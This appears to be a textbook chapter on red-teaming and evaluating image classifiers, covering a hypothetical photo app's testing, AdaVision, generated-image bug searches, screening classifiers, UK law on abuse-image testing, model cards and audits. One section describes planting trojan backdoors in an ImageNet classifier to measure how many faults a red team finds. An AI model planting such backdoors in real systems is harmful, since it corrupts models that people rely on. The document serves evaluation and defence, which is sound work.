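The company first writes down what the team will test and what counts as a finding. The team will test the exact weights, threshold and label vocabulary planned for release. A finding is any label on a photo of a person that would rate severity level 3 or 4. The company also has to choose between a broad search and a thorough look at one hazard, because three weeks isn't long enough for both. Finally, it writes down whose photos testers may use (their own, and those of people who have agreed) and whom to call if a failure also affects the version already in use.

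Testers start with the app as a user sees it, then get the raw scores for every label. If a photo of a child scores 0.45 for "monkey" and the threshold is 0.5, the app hasn't failed, but similar photos are worth testing next. The team records such near misses separately from failures that users would see.

The choice of people affects what the team finds. Feffer and colleagues looked at six exercises on language models, in which the teams were made up of hand-picked experts, crowd workers or visitors to an event, or other language models. Crowd workers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two of the exercises lasted six or seven months. Some testers with little time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce. The photo company could avoid this by giving each tester an area to cover and paying by the hour instead of by the failure. It needs engineers who know how classifiers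 go wrong, as well as people from the groups that an insulting label would hurt, with albums from several countries.

Suppose a tester notices a raised "monkey" score on a photo of her son hanging from a climbing frame at dusk. She photographs him hanging there at noon, then standing on the ground at dusk, and the score drops both times. When she photographs him hanging there on a darker evening, the app displays the "monkey" label. She now suspects that raised arms and poor light together cause the error, and she can test this on photos of other children.

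The tester logs every attempt, including those that found nothing, with the image file, the model version, the threshold, all the scores and the time spent. Without a record of the attempts that found nothing, nobody could later tell whether the tester had spent 40 hours or ten minutes on an area with no findings.

A colleague then reruns the same file to rule out a mistake, and the team collects 200 new photos of other children in the same pose and light. If 14 of the photos get an animal label, the failure rate in these conditions is 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 11%. This is not the failure rate for the whole app, because the team chose these conditions after finding a failure in them.

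The team then triages each failure, rating its severity before estimating its frequency. An animal label on a child is level 4, no matter how unusual the pose. If one in 50,000 uploads fits the description, the app will receive 2,000 such photos a day and label about 140 of the children as animals.

After engineers change the model, the team retests it on photos that the engineers haven't seen, and another tester looks for failures in similar conditions, such as children on swings. The company also reruns the full suite, because the fix may have broken something else. Even if 300 new photos produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for this condition is 1%, or 20 children a day.

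The finding then becomes a regression test, with a description of the condition, a set of photos, the forbidden labels and a pass criterion. The company should keep the description as well as the photos, so that testers can collect new photos when the old ones leak into the training data.

### AdaVision

A tester with only one family album will soon run out of photos to test. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaVision, a tool that let testers search five billion web images for a model's failures. The models it tested are now old, but the study is still useful because it compared people's results with and without the tool's main features.

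The user types a topic, such as "stop sign". CLIP finds the images closest to those words, and the model under test processes them. The user marks a few results as passed, failed or off-topic. AdaVision then blends the vectors of up to three on-topic images, preferring failures, into a single vector $u$, and combines this with the vector for the words, $w$, to make the next search query:

$$\text{query} = \frac{u\,\sin\bigl((1-r)\,\theta\bigr) + w\,\sin(r\,\theta)}{\sin\theta}$$

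Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors and $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. When $r$ is near 0, the search returns images that look like the earlier failures, and when $r$ is near 1, it returns images that match the words. Over several rounds, the search might narrow from "stop sign" to stop signs partly covered in snow. A small classifier, retrained on the user's marks after every round, ranks likely failures first. When a topic is exhausted, the language model GPT-3 suggests others in response to questions such as what conditions would make a stop sign hard to see.

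Forty people with graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field tried the tool. Sixteen tested a classifier, ViT-H/14, on bananas and brooms, 16 tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs, and eight tested a captioning model on scenes that a visually impaired person might meet. Each person used the full tool for one round of 15 to 20 minutes and a plain search by topic for another.

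The study's 40 participants found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as with plain search. Twelve of them found two or more distinct bugs (kinds of image on which the model often failed) with the full tool, compared with one using plain search. In one bug, the classifier tended to predict "microwave" whenever an image showed a kitchen countertop. Plain search lacked the topic suggestions, automatic sorting and adaptive search, so the study can't show how much each contributed. In a separate trial on 12 topics, adaptive search helped by itself.

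Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino, which clusters a model's errors on a fixed test set and writes a caption for each cluster. They collected new images to match each description and measured how often the models failed:

| Source of the descriptions | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, first captioning method | 8.6% | 20.4% |
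| Domino, second captioning method | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| People using AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The paper summarises this as failure rates two to three times as high, though the ratios in the table run from 2.2 to 3.9. The comparison favoured AdaVision in some ways. Its entries were the five topics with the most failures for each object, one of the researchers ran the sessions for two of the six objects, and the new images came from the same web collection that users had searched. But the team also helped Domino by leaving out its nonsensical or off-target captions, which made up a third of those from one method and over 60% from the other, and which a red team using Domino would have wasted time on.

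Finally, the team retrained ViT-H/14 on 600 images from the AdaVision topics. Its accuracy on other images from those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, and its accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%. It did no worse on 19 contrasting topics, such as kitchens that do contain a microwave, so it hadn't just stopped using the microwave label. But retraining on 600 ordinary web photos of the same six objects raised accuracy on the AdaVision topics to 82.5%, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on finding the bugs. A company needs this kind of comparison to know whether a red team's findings helped to fix its model.

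### Searching with generated pictures

*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) describes a fully automated search for failures. An image generator makes many pictures from a prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and the classifier labels them. The program groups the misclassified pictures, and a captioning model describes them, for example as a fly on a yellow flower. The generator then makes new pictures from that caption. If the classifier fails more often on these than on the original pictures, the program shortens the caption to find which detail causes the failures.

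They ran this on a ResNet-50:

| Mistake | Detail in the caption | Rate without the detail | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat labelled "snow leopard" | Green background | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly labelled "bee" | On a flower | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" | In a net | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

Generating pictures makes it possible to study very rare mistakes, and the team made 9.1 million pictures to measure the rate of the rarest one. But a failure on a generated picture may be the result of an error by the generator. Even with unambiguous prompts, the generator drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time, a higher rate than the classifier's overall failure rate on ordinary generated pictures of any of the three animals.

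The generator's pictures also differ from real photos in what they show and how hard they are to classify. About 9% of its crayfish pictures included a blue crayfish, though perhaps only one in 10,000 is blue. The classifier failed on only 0.11% of the generated Persian cats but on 16% of those in ImageNet's test set, perhaps because the generator produces typical-looking cats. The classifier was five times as likely to mistake a cat for a snow leopard when the background was snow as when it was green, but the automatic search had found only the green background.

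For these reasons, testers need to confirm generated failures on real photos. Wiles and colleagues used Google Image Search to find 30 photos for each of four queries. The classifier mistook flies for bees in none of the ordinary photos and in two of the photos with flowers. It mistook crayfish for fences in none of the ordinary photos and in four of the photos with nets. If flowers made no difference, both bee errors would fall in the flower group about a quarter of the time. If nets made no difference, all four fence errors would fall in the net group about 6% of the time. The evidence is therefore fairly good for nets and weak for flowers. The photo company would want several hundred photos before it trusted either result.

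In another experiment, they collected 12,332 generated pictures that one ResNet-50 got wrong, then tested them on a second copy trained in the same way from a different random seed. The second copy got 78% of them wrong, so retraining alone removed 22% of the failures. If a company retrains its model to fix a bug and retests only the original pictures, it may therefore mistake a chance improvement for the effect of the fix.

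SeFaR, the 2026 tool that exposed the driving model's trouble with green cars, works in a similar way but edits existing images.

### Faults planted on purpose

When a red team finds nine faults in a model, nobody knows how many it missed. Secretly planting faults in a copy of the model gives a way to estimate this. If the team finds 12 of 20 planted faults, its detection rate for those faults is 60%. If the nine other faults it found were equally easy to find, there would be about 15 such faults in total, with about six still undiscovered.

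In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used planted faults to compare tools that might help a red team. They put 12 faults into an ImageNet classifier by altering or relabelling a small share of its training images. These faults, known as trojans, each make a particular trigger produce a particular wrong label. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face, that produced labels such as "bullfrog". Four were visual styles applied to the whole picture, such as jaguar fur. The other four were ordinary objects. For example, the model tended to label a photo containing a fork "cicada". The objects worked only 31–43% of the time, compared with at least 82% for the patches and styles.

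The team first tried 16 saliency tools, which draw heat maps of the parts of an image that influenced the model's answer. They gave the tools pictures that already contained a trigger patch and checked whether the maps highlighted it. Most of the tools did little better, if at all, than a simple program that marks edges. A red team also wouldn't normally have such pictures, because it wouldn't know what the trigger was.

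Feature synthesis tools start from the wrong label and build an image or patch that maximizes that label's score, in the hope that the result will resemble the trigger. One team tested seven existing methods and two new ones, and showed the resulting pictures to 1,000 people. Each person saw the output of one method, or of all nine together, and chose the trigger for each fault from eight options.

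Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none helped them identify the styles. If people who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, a score of 50% would mean only about 43% had recognised it. Showing people the output of all nine methods gave the best results, though the lead over the best single method could have been due to chance.

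These results probably overstate how well the tools would find real faults. The people chose from eight options, while a red team has to think of the answer itself. The tools were also given the wrong label to aim for. A red team could do the same with the photo company's list of animal labels, but not with an insult that nobody has thought of. Casper and colleagues add that models tend to learn planted associations unusually strongly, which may make them easier to find than real bugs.

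The same problem affects the estimate of undiscovered faults. If real faults are half as easy to find as planted ones, the team that found nine has found only 30% of them, and 21 remain instead of six. The company should therefore plant faults that resemble its real ones, such as an animal label that appears on some photos of people with umbrellas, and treat the detection rate as an upper limit. It must also make sure the sabotaged copy never reaches users.

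### Public contests

Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) invited the public to search one of the company's image models for harm. The model predicted which part of a picture people would look at first, rather than classifying images, and Twitter used the prediction to crop photos. Users had complained in 2020 that the crops treated people unequally, and Twitter's own tests had confirmed it. The company had begun showing many photos uncropped before the contest opened. Entrants received the model and the cropping code, and had from 30 July to 6 August 2021 to take part.

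There were five prizes of between $500 and $3,500, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021). The findings come from Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*:

| Prize | What the entry found |
|---|---|
| First | The model preferred faces that were slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned |
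| Second | In group photos, it rarely picked out people with white hair |
| Third | In memes, it favoured English over Arabic script |
| Most innovative | It preferred emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable | Adding a plain border to a picture could prevent the cropping |

Entrants raised some groups that Twitter's earlier work hadn't covered, including veterans, religious groups and people with disabilities. Some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning. Several entries reported similar harms. Many duplicates suggest that entrants of this kind have few common failures left to find, but there could still be many failures that affect people who didn't enter.

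The judges scored these varied findings partly by the type of harm, and they considered the argument as well as the code. Twitter said writing these rules was the hardest part.

AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but pointed out that the algorithm was relatively unimportant and that anyone could already test it by posting pictures. The prizes totaled $7,000, an average of $1,400 per winner, and the other entrants got nothing. A contest can be a cheap way to hear from many people, but this one took place after the harm. A developer that wants the same benefit before release has to let outsiders use an unreleased model.

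Not every "bias bounty" involves red-teaming an existing model. In Humane Intelligence's *Bias Bounty 2* (2024), run with the company Revontulet, entrants had to build a new model that sorted images into hateful and not hateful.

### Whether the term covers too much

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 104 research papers on red-teaming and related attacks on generative AI. In 20 of them, people did the testing by hand, and in 42 they had help from AI. Another 14 used automated search, and 28 attacked a specific part of a system, such as its training data. The six exercises at companies and public events varied just as much, and only three led to any published examples of what testers had found. A company that says it has red-teamed a model could therefore mean an hour of volunteers' time or half a year of experts' time. Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every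 risk comes close to "security theater".

Each of six red-teaming exercises uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. An open-ended search can't follow a detailed script, because testers with precise instructions tend to find only what the instructions describe.

The six cases came from public reports, and companies may be less likely to publicise a search that found nothing, so the success rate is probably an overestimate. The reply is still a good reason to run red-team exercises, but a company's claim to have run one is uninformative unless the company also says who searched, for how long, with what access and for which harms.

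### When the red team finds nothing grave

Suppose the photo company's red team finds no level 3 or 4 failures in its three weeks. That result shows the model is safe only if several assumptions hold.

A red team may not have looked where the serious failures are. Its log can show that testers spent 60 hours on images of children and none on images of people in religious dress, but it can't reveal a gap that nobody on the team thought of. For example, Twitter's staff had already studied the company's image-cropping model when outsiders found new problems with it.

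A clean search is reassuring only if the team was also likely to find any failure within its scope. Suppose the company put the chance of at least one grave failure at 50% before the search, and tests with planted faults suggest that the team would find such a failure 60% of the time. After a clean search, the chance of a grave failure is still 29%. Bringing it below 5% would require a detection rate of about 95%, far above what any tool achieved in Casper and colleagues' much easier test.

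Testers have to recognise a serious failure and be willing to report it. A tester who doesn't know a community's wedding clothes may see nothing wrong when the classifier labels them "costume". Feffer and colleagues warn that an internal team's conflict of interest may stop it from ever recommending a step as drastic as blocking a release.

The model that the team tested also has to be the one that users get, not a copy that engineers retrained the following week.

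Finally, the failures the team misses have to be too rare to matter. If the team tried 20,000 photos chosen at random, it would have an 82% chance of missing an error that affects one photo in 100,000. At 100 million photos a day, the app would make that error 1,000 times a day. A skilled team doesn't choose photos at random, so it should do better, but no one can tell from its log how much better.

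## Testing classifiers that screen for unsafe images

Some image classifiers screen for unsafe images, usually sexual, violent, hateful or illegal ones. Social networks run them on uploads, and developers of image generators run them on each new image before the user sees it. Ordinary test methods still apply, but people disagree about which images are unsafe, and companies' policies differ, so a flag that is correct on one site can be an error on another. Unsafe images are also rare among ordinary uploads, and most people cannot legally possess some of the images that a thorough test would need.

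### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the photo company introduces shared albums and screens a million uploads, of which 1 in 1,000 is unsafe. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

Of the 10,940 flags, 9,990 are wrong, or about 91%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of images that are unsafe, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate:

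$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. At 100 million photos a day, the original classifier would produce about 1.1 million flags, and reviewing each for ten seconds would take about 3,000 hours a day. Automatically deleting flagged photos would remove nearly a million harmless ones a day.

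A second classifier could recheck the flagged photos. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 903 unsafe and 100 safe photos would remain, a precision of 90%. But models trained on similar pictures tend to misclassify the same ones, so testers have to measure the pair together.

Most test sets hide the problem because they contain far too many unsafe images. *KidsNanny* (2026), which describes a child-safety screening system, used 1,054 images, 683 of them unsafe. On that mix, the photo company's classifier would have 99.4% precision.

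KidsNanny also reports results on 11,685 images that contained no people, and every model compared correctly passed about 99% of them. The paper describes this as nearly saturated, but it means a false positive rate of about 1%, the same rate that makes 91% of the photo company's flags wrong. The sample is large enough to distinguish a rate of 1% (117 false flags) from one of 0.1% (12). Beach, breastfeeding and medical photos would be a harder test than images without people, which are easy cases.

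### UnsafeBench

*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) is an early, broad comparison of classifiers that screen for unsafe images. It uses 11 categories from the content policy of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual, shocking, illegal activity, deception, political, health and spam. Whether some of these categories count as unsafe depends heavily on the company's policy. Many websites allow political pictures, for example.

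The team turned the categories into 158 search phrases, with examples suggested by a language model, and used them to search a huge collection of web images and a gallery of AI-generated ones. The searches returned 12,932 images. Two members of the team labelled each image safe, unsafe or unclear, and a third decided when they disagreed. Dropping the 2,786 unclear images left 10,146, of which 40% were unsafe. Even the safe images had turned up in searches for unsafe content, so they were probably harder to classify than ordinary photos.

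The team tested five small, specialised classifiers and three general vision-language models, and scored them by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 depends on the mix of images because it is calculated partly from precision, which changes with the mix. The photo company's classifier would have an F1 of 0.97 on the KidsNanny mix and 0.16 on the company's own uploads.

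GPT-4V, a general model from OpenAI, had the best overall score, 0.709. The other two general models scored 0.559 and 0.549. The specialised classifiers had large gaps in coverage. SD_Filter and NudeNet covered only sexual images, and Q16 covered nine categories but not sexual images or spam.

Seven of the eight models covered sexual images, and five of those scored lower on AI-generated pictures than on real ones:

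| Classifier | F1, real images | F1, AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| SD_Filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |

Not every classifier showed this drop. MultiHeaded, which was trained only on AI-generated images, did much better on them than on real ones, as expected from distribution shift. GPT-4V's score over all 11 categories hardly changed, from 0.712 to 0.707. The real and generated images also differed in content, so part of each gap may come from one set being harder.

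Hateful images were among the hardest to classify. Q16 had the best F1 score, 0.533, followed by GPT-4V with 0.423. GPT-4V missed fewer hateful images than Q16 (14.4% compared with 30.6%) but wrongly flagged more safe ones (42.5% compared with 16.6%). A site that most wanted to avoid missing hateful images would prefer GPT-4V, despite its lower F1 score. Both models missed 58 of the same hateful images.

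The wording of the instructions also affected the scores. GPT-4V scored 0.61 when the team asked it only to classify an image as safe or unsafe, and 0.68 or 0.71 when they included a definition. A test result therefore applies to a model and its instructions together. GPT-4V cost about $20 per 1,000 images, or $2 million a day for the photo company. These models are now old, and their scores and prices are not a good guide to current ones.

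### How well people agree

For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), Leng, Chu and colleagues needed an automatic checker to label 82,880 pictures from image generators. To choose one, they had two people label 400 pictures as safe or unsafe and settle disagreements by discussion. They then tested three checkers on those pictures. SD Safety Checker matched 59.0% of the agreed labels, Unsafe Diffusion 73.5% and OpenAI's Moderation API 89.2%.

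With 400 pictures, the margins of error are three to five percentage points, so the ranking is clear. But agreement doesn't separate missed unsafe images from false alarms. If 41% of the pictures were unsafe, a program that called everything safe would also score 59%.

Before any discussion, the two people had a Cohen's kappa of 0.786. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the share of images on which two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then:

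$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two people each call 40% of the images unsafe. By chance, they would both say "unsafe" on 16% and both say "safe" on 36%, so the expected chance agreement, $p_e$, is 52%. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.79. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Leng and colleagues' kappa suggests that the two people agreed on roughly 90% of the pictures, provided that neither label was rare. On the other 10%, one of them had to change their label, so each matched the final labels about 95% of the time on average. A similar person who had taken no part in the discussion would probably do slightly worse. The highest score we can reasonably expect from a classifier is therefore between 90% and 95%, and the Moderation API's 89.2% is close to that range. If a classifier scored 99%,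 it would more likely be because it had learned this pair's habits than because it judged pictures better than people do.

That ceiling applies only to these pictures and these two people, who both had at least a master's degree in computer science or a related field. *UnsafeBench* reports a kappa of only 0.47, using a version of the statistic for more than two annotators. Given the shares of safe, unsafe and unclear images, this corresponds to agreement on roughly two-thirds of the images. The benchmark still has one correct answer per image, so a model loses marks whenever its answer matches that of an outvoted annotator. Small score differences on such a test are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

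Kappa can also look poor when agreement is high. If two reviewers each flag 1% of ordinary uploads and agree on 99% of all images, kappa is only 0.49, because they would agree on 98% by chance. Testers should publish both kappa and the percentage agreement.

The photo company could have five people from different countries label each test image, then report the classifier's results separately for images with unanimous labels and images with disputed ones. It can demand nearly perfect results on the unanimous images. Many errors on the disputed images would be a reason to clarify the policy before concluding that the model is at fault.

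### What developers publish about newer models

Many newer screening models are general vision-language models with further training. According to *FVH-Bench* (2026), ShieldGemma 2 is one of these, and Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting down its general model Llama 4 Scout and adapting it to safety classification. Shieldstral (2026) treats screening as a series of yes-or-no questions and can work with different policies.

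*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that also accepts new categories in its instructions, so a company can change its policy without retraining. The paper reports accuracies of 92.0% and 91.3% on two test sets, ahead of the general model GPT-4o by 8.6% and 15.5%. This is newer evidence than *UnsafeBench* provides that a specialised model can beat a general one, but the team that built the model also built both test sets.

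The larger set is probably easier because of how the team built it. They kept a web image only if four models all placed it in its category, which removed images that are hard for models to classify. In later rounds of cleaning, they also used their own model to help choose which images to keep. If they did this with the test images too, it would have removed some that their model misclassifies. The smaller set of 2,863 images is better evidence because the team labelled it by hand, though 77% of its images are AI-generated.

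The scores also can't be compared with those from *UnsafeBench*, because the policies differ. The smaller set has categories for alcohol and identity cards, but none for spam or deception. To check whether a model follows a policy, the photo company could run it on the same picture of a wine glass twice, once with a policy that bans alcohol and once with a policy that allows it. A model that flags the picture both times isn't following the policy.

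Tests by outsiders can give a very different impression. In *Going PLACES* (2026), a red-teaming project in the Global South, participants collected AI-generated images they considered harmful. The researchers ran ShieldGemma 2 on these images with a threshold of 0.5, and 55.5% of them triggered none of its three categories. Violent images were the easiest for it to detect and sexually explicit images the hardest, although sexual images were among the easiest in *UnsafeBench*.

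The 55.5% isn't simply a miss rate, because participants may have objected to things that none of the three categories covers, or had a stricter idea of what is sexually explicit. Either way, users from the same places would see the same images get through.

Leng and colleagues found a similar gap when they put a detector of "not safe for work" images behind several image generators. With one set of explicitly unsafe prompts, the share of pictures from a generator called Bagel that the Moderation API judged unsafe fell from 47.3% to 26.7%, so more than half of the unsafe pictures got past the detector. The prompts asked for violence, hate and political content as well as sex, and the detector may have missed some pictures because it wasn't built to look for all of these.

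A company choosing a screening model should ask for its recall and false positive rate in every category, along with the threshold and policy wording used to measure them. It should then measure both rates on its own users' images.

### Images that testers may not hold

UK law makes it a crime to create, possess or distribute child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images (UK government, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, 2026). A company therefore can't collect or generate its own test set of such images. Public benchmarks don't supply them either. Qu and colleagues state that their collection contains no such material, and their ethics board approved the work on the understanding that annotators would see nothing illegal. A high score for sexual images on a benchmark like this is not evidence that a classifier recognises child sexual abuse material.

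Software that looks for copies of known images is easier to test. The Home Office keeps a database of millions of files from UK police investigations, and border officers can scan a phone for copies in about 15 seconds without seeing the pictures. Engineers can test this kind of software by adding harmless files to a test database and checking whether the software finds copies of them. But the software only compares files with known ones, so it can't detect a new image.

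The photo company needs a classifier to find new images, and real examples to measure the classifier's recall. It would have to ask a body that is legally allowed to hold such images to run the classifier and return only the counts, so the company couldn't examine the failures or check the reference labels itself.

It could also test parts of the task on lawful images. For example, it could measure how well one model detects nudity in pictures of consenting adults and how well another recognises children in ordinary family photos. But good results on both parts wouldn't show how often the two models would catch an illegal image together.

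The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) states that the law either blocked developers of image generators from testing whether their models could produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or put them at significant legal risk for doing so. They therefore couldn't verify that their safeguards worked.

Since 29 June 2026, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against a list of offences, including possession of indecent photographs of children. The section doesn't itself permit testing. Parliament has to approve the regulations, and each tester needs an authorisation, which can come with conditions, fees and fines for breaking the rules. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and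 charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

Section 111 does not require testing. The children's charity NSPCC wanted testing to be compulsory, according to The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing to prevent creation of child sex abuse images*.

The defence also appears not to cover tests of classifiers. It applies to testing whether a technology was made to create prohibited material or could be used to create it, and a classifier doesn't create images. An authorised tester who tries to make an image generator produce illegal pictures might learn whether its built-in filter stops them, but the result would apply only to that generator's output. The photo company has no image generator, so it would still depend on a body that is already allowed to hold the images.

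## How results are reported to those who decide

The people who test a classifier rarely decide whether to release it. Someone else makes that decision from a written report, often without seeing a single misclassified image. Different readers of the same results also have different decisions to make:

| Reader | Decision | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Head of product | Whether to release this version, and to whom | Which grave failures remain possible, and how long a fix would take |
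| Risk committee | Whether the company can accept the remaining risk | How many people the model could harm, which people, and what nobody tested |
| Buyer, such as a school district | Whether the product suits its own use | Error rates at the threshold it will use, on images like its own |
| Regulator | Whether the company's claims and precautions meet the law | The evidence for each public claim, and what the company knew when |

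The people in the photos have an interest too, though few reports are written with them in mind.

### Model cards

A model card is a one- or two-page document that a developer publishes with a model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the format. Its nine sections cover what the model is, what it is for, which factors might affect how well it works, how the developer measured its performance, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical questions, and any further warnings or advice. Factors include a person's age, the camera and the lighting. The developer lists the factors that could matter and, separately, the ones it tested, so readers can see which ones it did not test.

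Mitchell and colleagues filled in a model card for a classifier that detects smiles. They listed gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lighting and humidity as factors that could matter, but tested only gender and age because their public collection of celebrity photos had no labels for the rest. The classifier's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, and it missed real smiles more often in men than in women. They suggested it might be most useful where detecting smiles matters more than detecting their absence, as in an app that looks for fun moments. They also ruled out using it to judge emotions, since annotators had labelled only what the faces looked like.

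A buyer could make a sensible decision from this card, but only for a product that uses the same threshold of 0.5. A buyer who sets it at 0.8 will get different error rates. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that online cards include a slider for changing the threshold. A card can also mislead by omission. The photo company could truthfully report that its app finds at least 98% of people in every age and skin-tone group, but leave out the test for animal labels.

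Mitchell and colleagues accept that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and they doubt that any standard format will soon prevent misleading cards. They intended cards to accompany a model after a careful review had found that its foreseeable benefits outweigh its risks, so the head of product needs something else for the review itself. Mitchell and colleagues also hoped that people affected by a model would use its card to understand it or seek a remedy, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that cards serve practitioners and regulators better.

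Published cards often omit the test results altogether. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, though these accounted for about 90% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to find out which sections developers had filled in:

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
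|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

The researchers' software found performance figures in only 26.9% of completed evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards, although it may have missed some that appeared only in tables. The figures were mostly averages over a whole test set. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the completed limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not intended for production. A disclaimer may protect the developer, but a buyer can't tell from it which images the model gets wrong.

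These figures are four years old and cover models of every kind, many of them from hobbyists, so they are weak evidence of what companies now disclose about image classifiers. They do suggest that writing time isn't the main obstacle. One of the researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in an average of 40 minutes each, though running new tests would have taken far longer. Developers may also be more likely to fill in a section if software does it. Only 2% of cards had a section on environmental impact, and model-building tools had written about 85% of those automatically. The photo company could have its test software write the results for every slice straight into the card, which would also make bad results harder to omit.

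### Audit files and risk registers

An internal audit file is a much fuller record, which employees compile before release to check a product against the company's own standards. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, propose an audit in five stages:

1. **Scoping.** Auditors establish what the product is for and whom it could harm.
2. **Mapping.** They record who built it and how its parts fit together, and begin a list of possible failures.
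3. **Collecting documents.** They gather the model card, a description of the training data and other records.
4. **Testing.** They try to provoke the failures that matter most.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on fixes with the engineers.

All the documents go into a design history file, an idea borrowed from medical device makers, who must keep a record of how they designed and checked each product. A report then summarizes the file for the people who decide.

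Raji and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented company whose photo booths take a picture when someone smiles. The auditors realise that this seemingly harmless product could exclude people with autism and people from cultures where smiling for photos is less common. One possible remedy is to leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on. A report on the classifier's accuracy would be unlikely to lead anyone to this remedy, because it changes the booth rather than the model.

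Internal auditors can inspect training data and unreleased versions that outsiders seldom see, but they work for the company they audit. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that this makes independence difficult, and warn that audits could become "simply acts of reputation management". The file is long, so an executive who reads only the summary depends on whoever chose what went into it. If documents are missing, auditors may write them afterwards or ask the engineers to do so. These documents need a clear date, since a list of hazards written after the tests can easily be made to match what the tests covered. The paper's examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how often such an audit would stop a bad release.

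A risk register is a list of things that could go wrong, usually with a rating, a person responsible and a current status for each. Raji and colleagues report that internal auditors in less regulated industries often build one by asking product teams what could go wrong at every step. Committees like registers because they are easy to scan, but each entry leaves out a lot.

The rating often combines severity with likelihood, as in Raji and colleagues' risk chart, which gives each risk a single grade of high, mid or low. A rare but serious error and a common but trivial one could both get a "mid". The status of two faults may likewise be "closed" even though testers checked one fix on 300 photos and the other on 30,000. The photo company should therefore give severity and likelihood in separate columns, and replace "closed" with the result of the retest. These changes won't reveal risks that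 nobody entered in the register. Raji and colleagues cite criticism that governance based only on risk failed to anticipate the 2008 financial crisis.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and ties each of these to evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method from the University of York for making such cases for machine learning. The method combines reusable patterns of argument with a six-stage process for producing the evidence as the model is developed. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), researchers applied AMLAS to a car's emergency braking component, which is meant to respond to pedestrians, and noted that the process results in 34 pieces of evidence.

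The photo company might start with the claim that its app puts an animal label on at most 1 in 100,000 photos that show a person and no animal. The argument could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The company tested the model it will release | Matching digital fingerprints of the weights, threshold and label vocabulary | Engineers compress the model after the test |
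| The list of forbidden labels includes every animal | Two reviewers' check of the full vocabulary | Someone later adds "orangutan" |
| The app gave no forbidden label in 300,000 test photos | The test log, and a second run by another tester | An error in the scoring code |
| The photos are independent enough for the usual calculation | A record showing one photo per person | Many photos from the same few parties |
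| The photos are at least as hard as those that users upload | A comparison of lighting, ages and poses with photos from consenting users | Too few children in unusual poses |

The claim is established only if all five sub-claims are true. If a committee considers each of them 95% likely and treats them as independent, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. The table also makes it easier to see what to check next. For example, more test photos would strengthen the evidence in the third row but not in the second.

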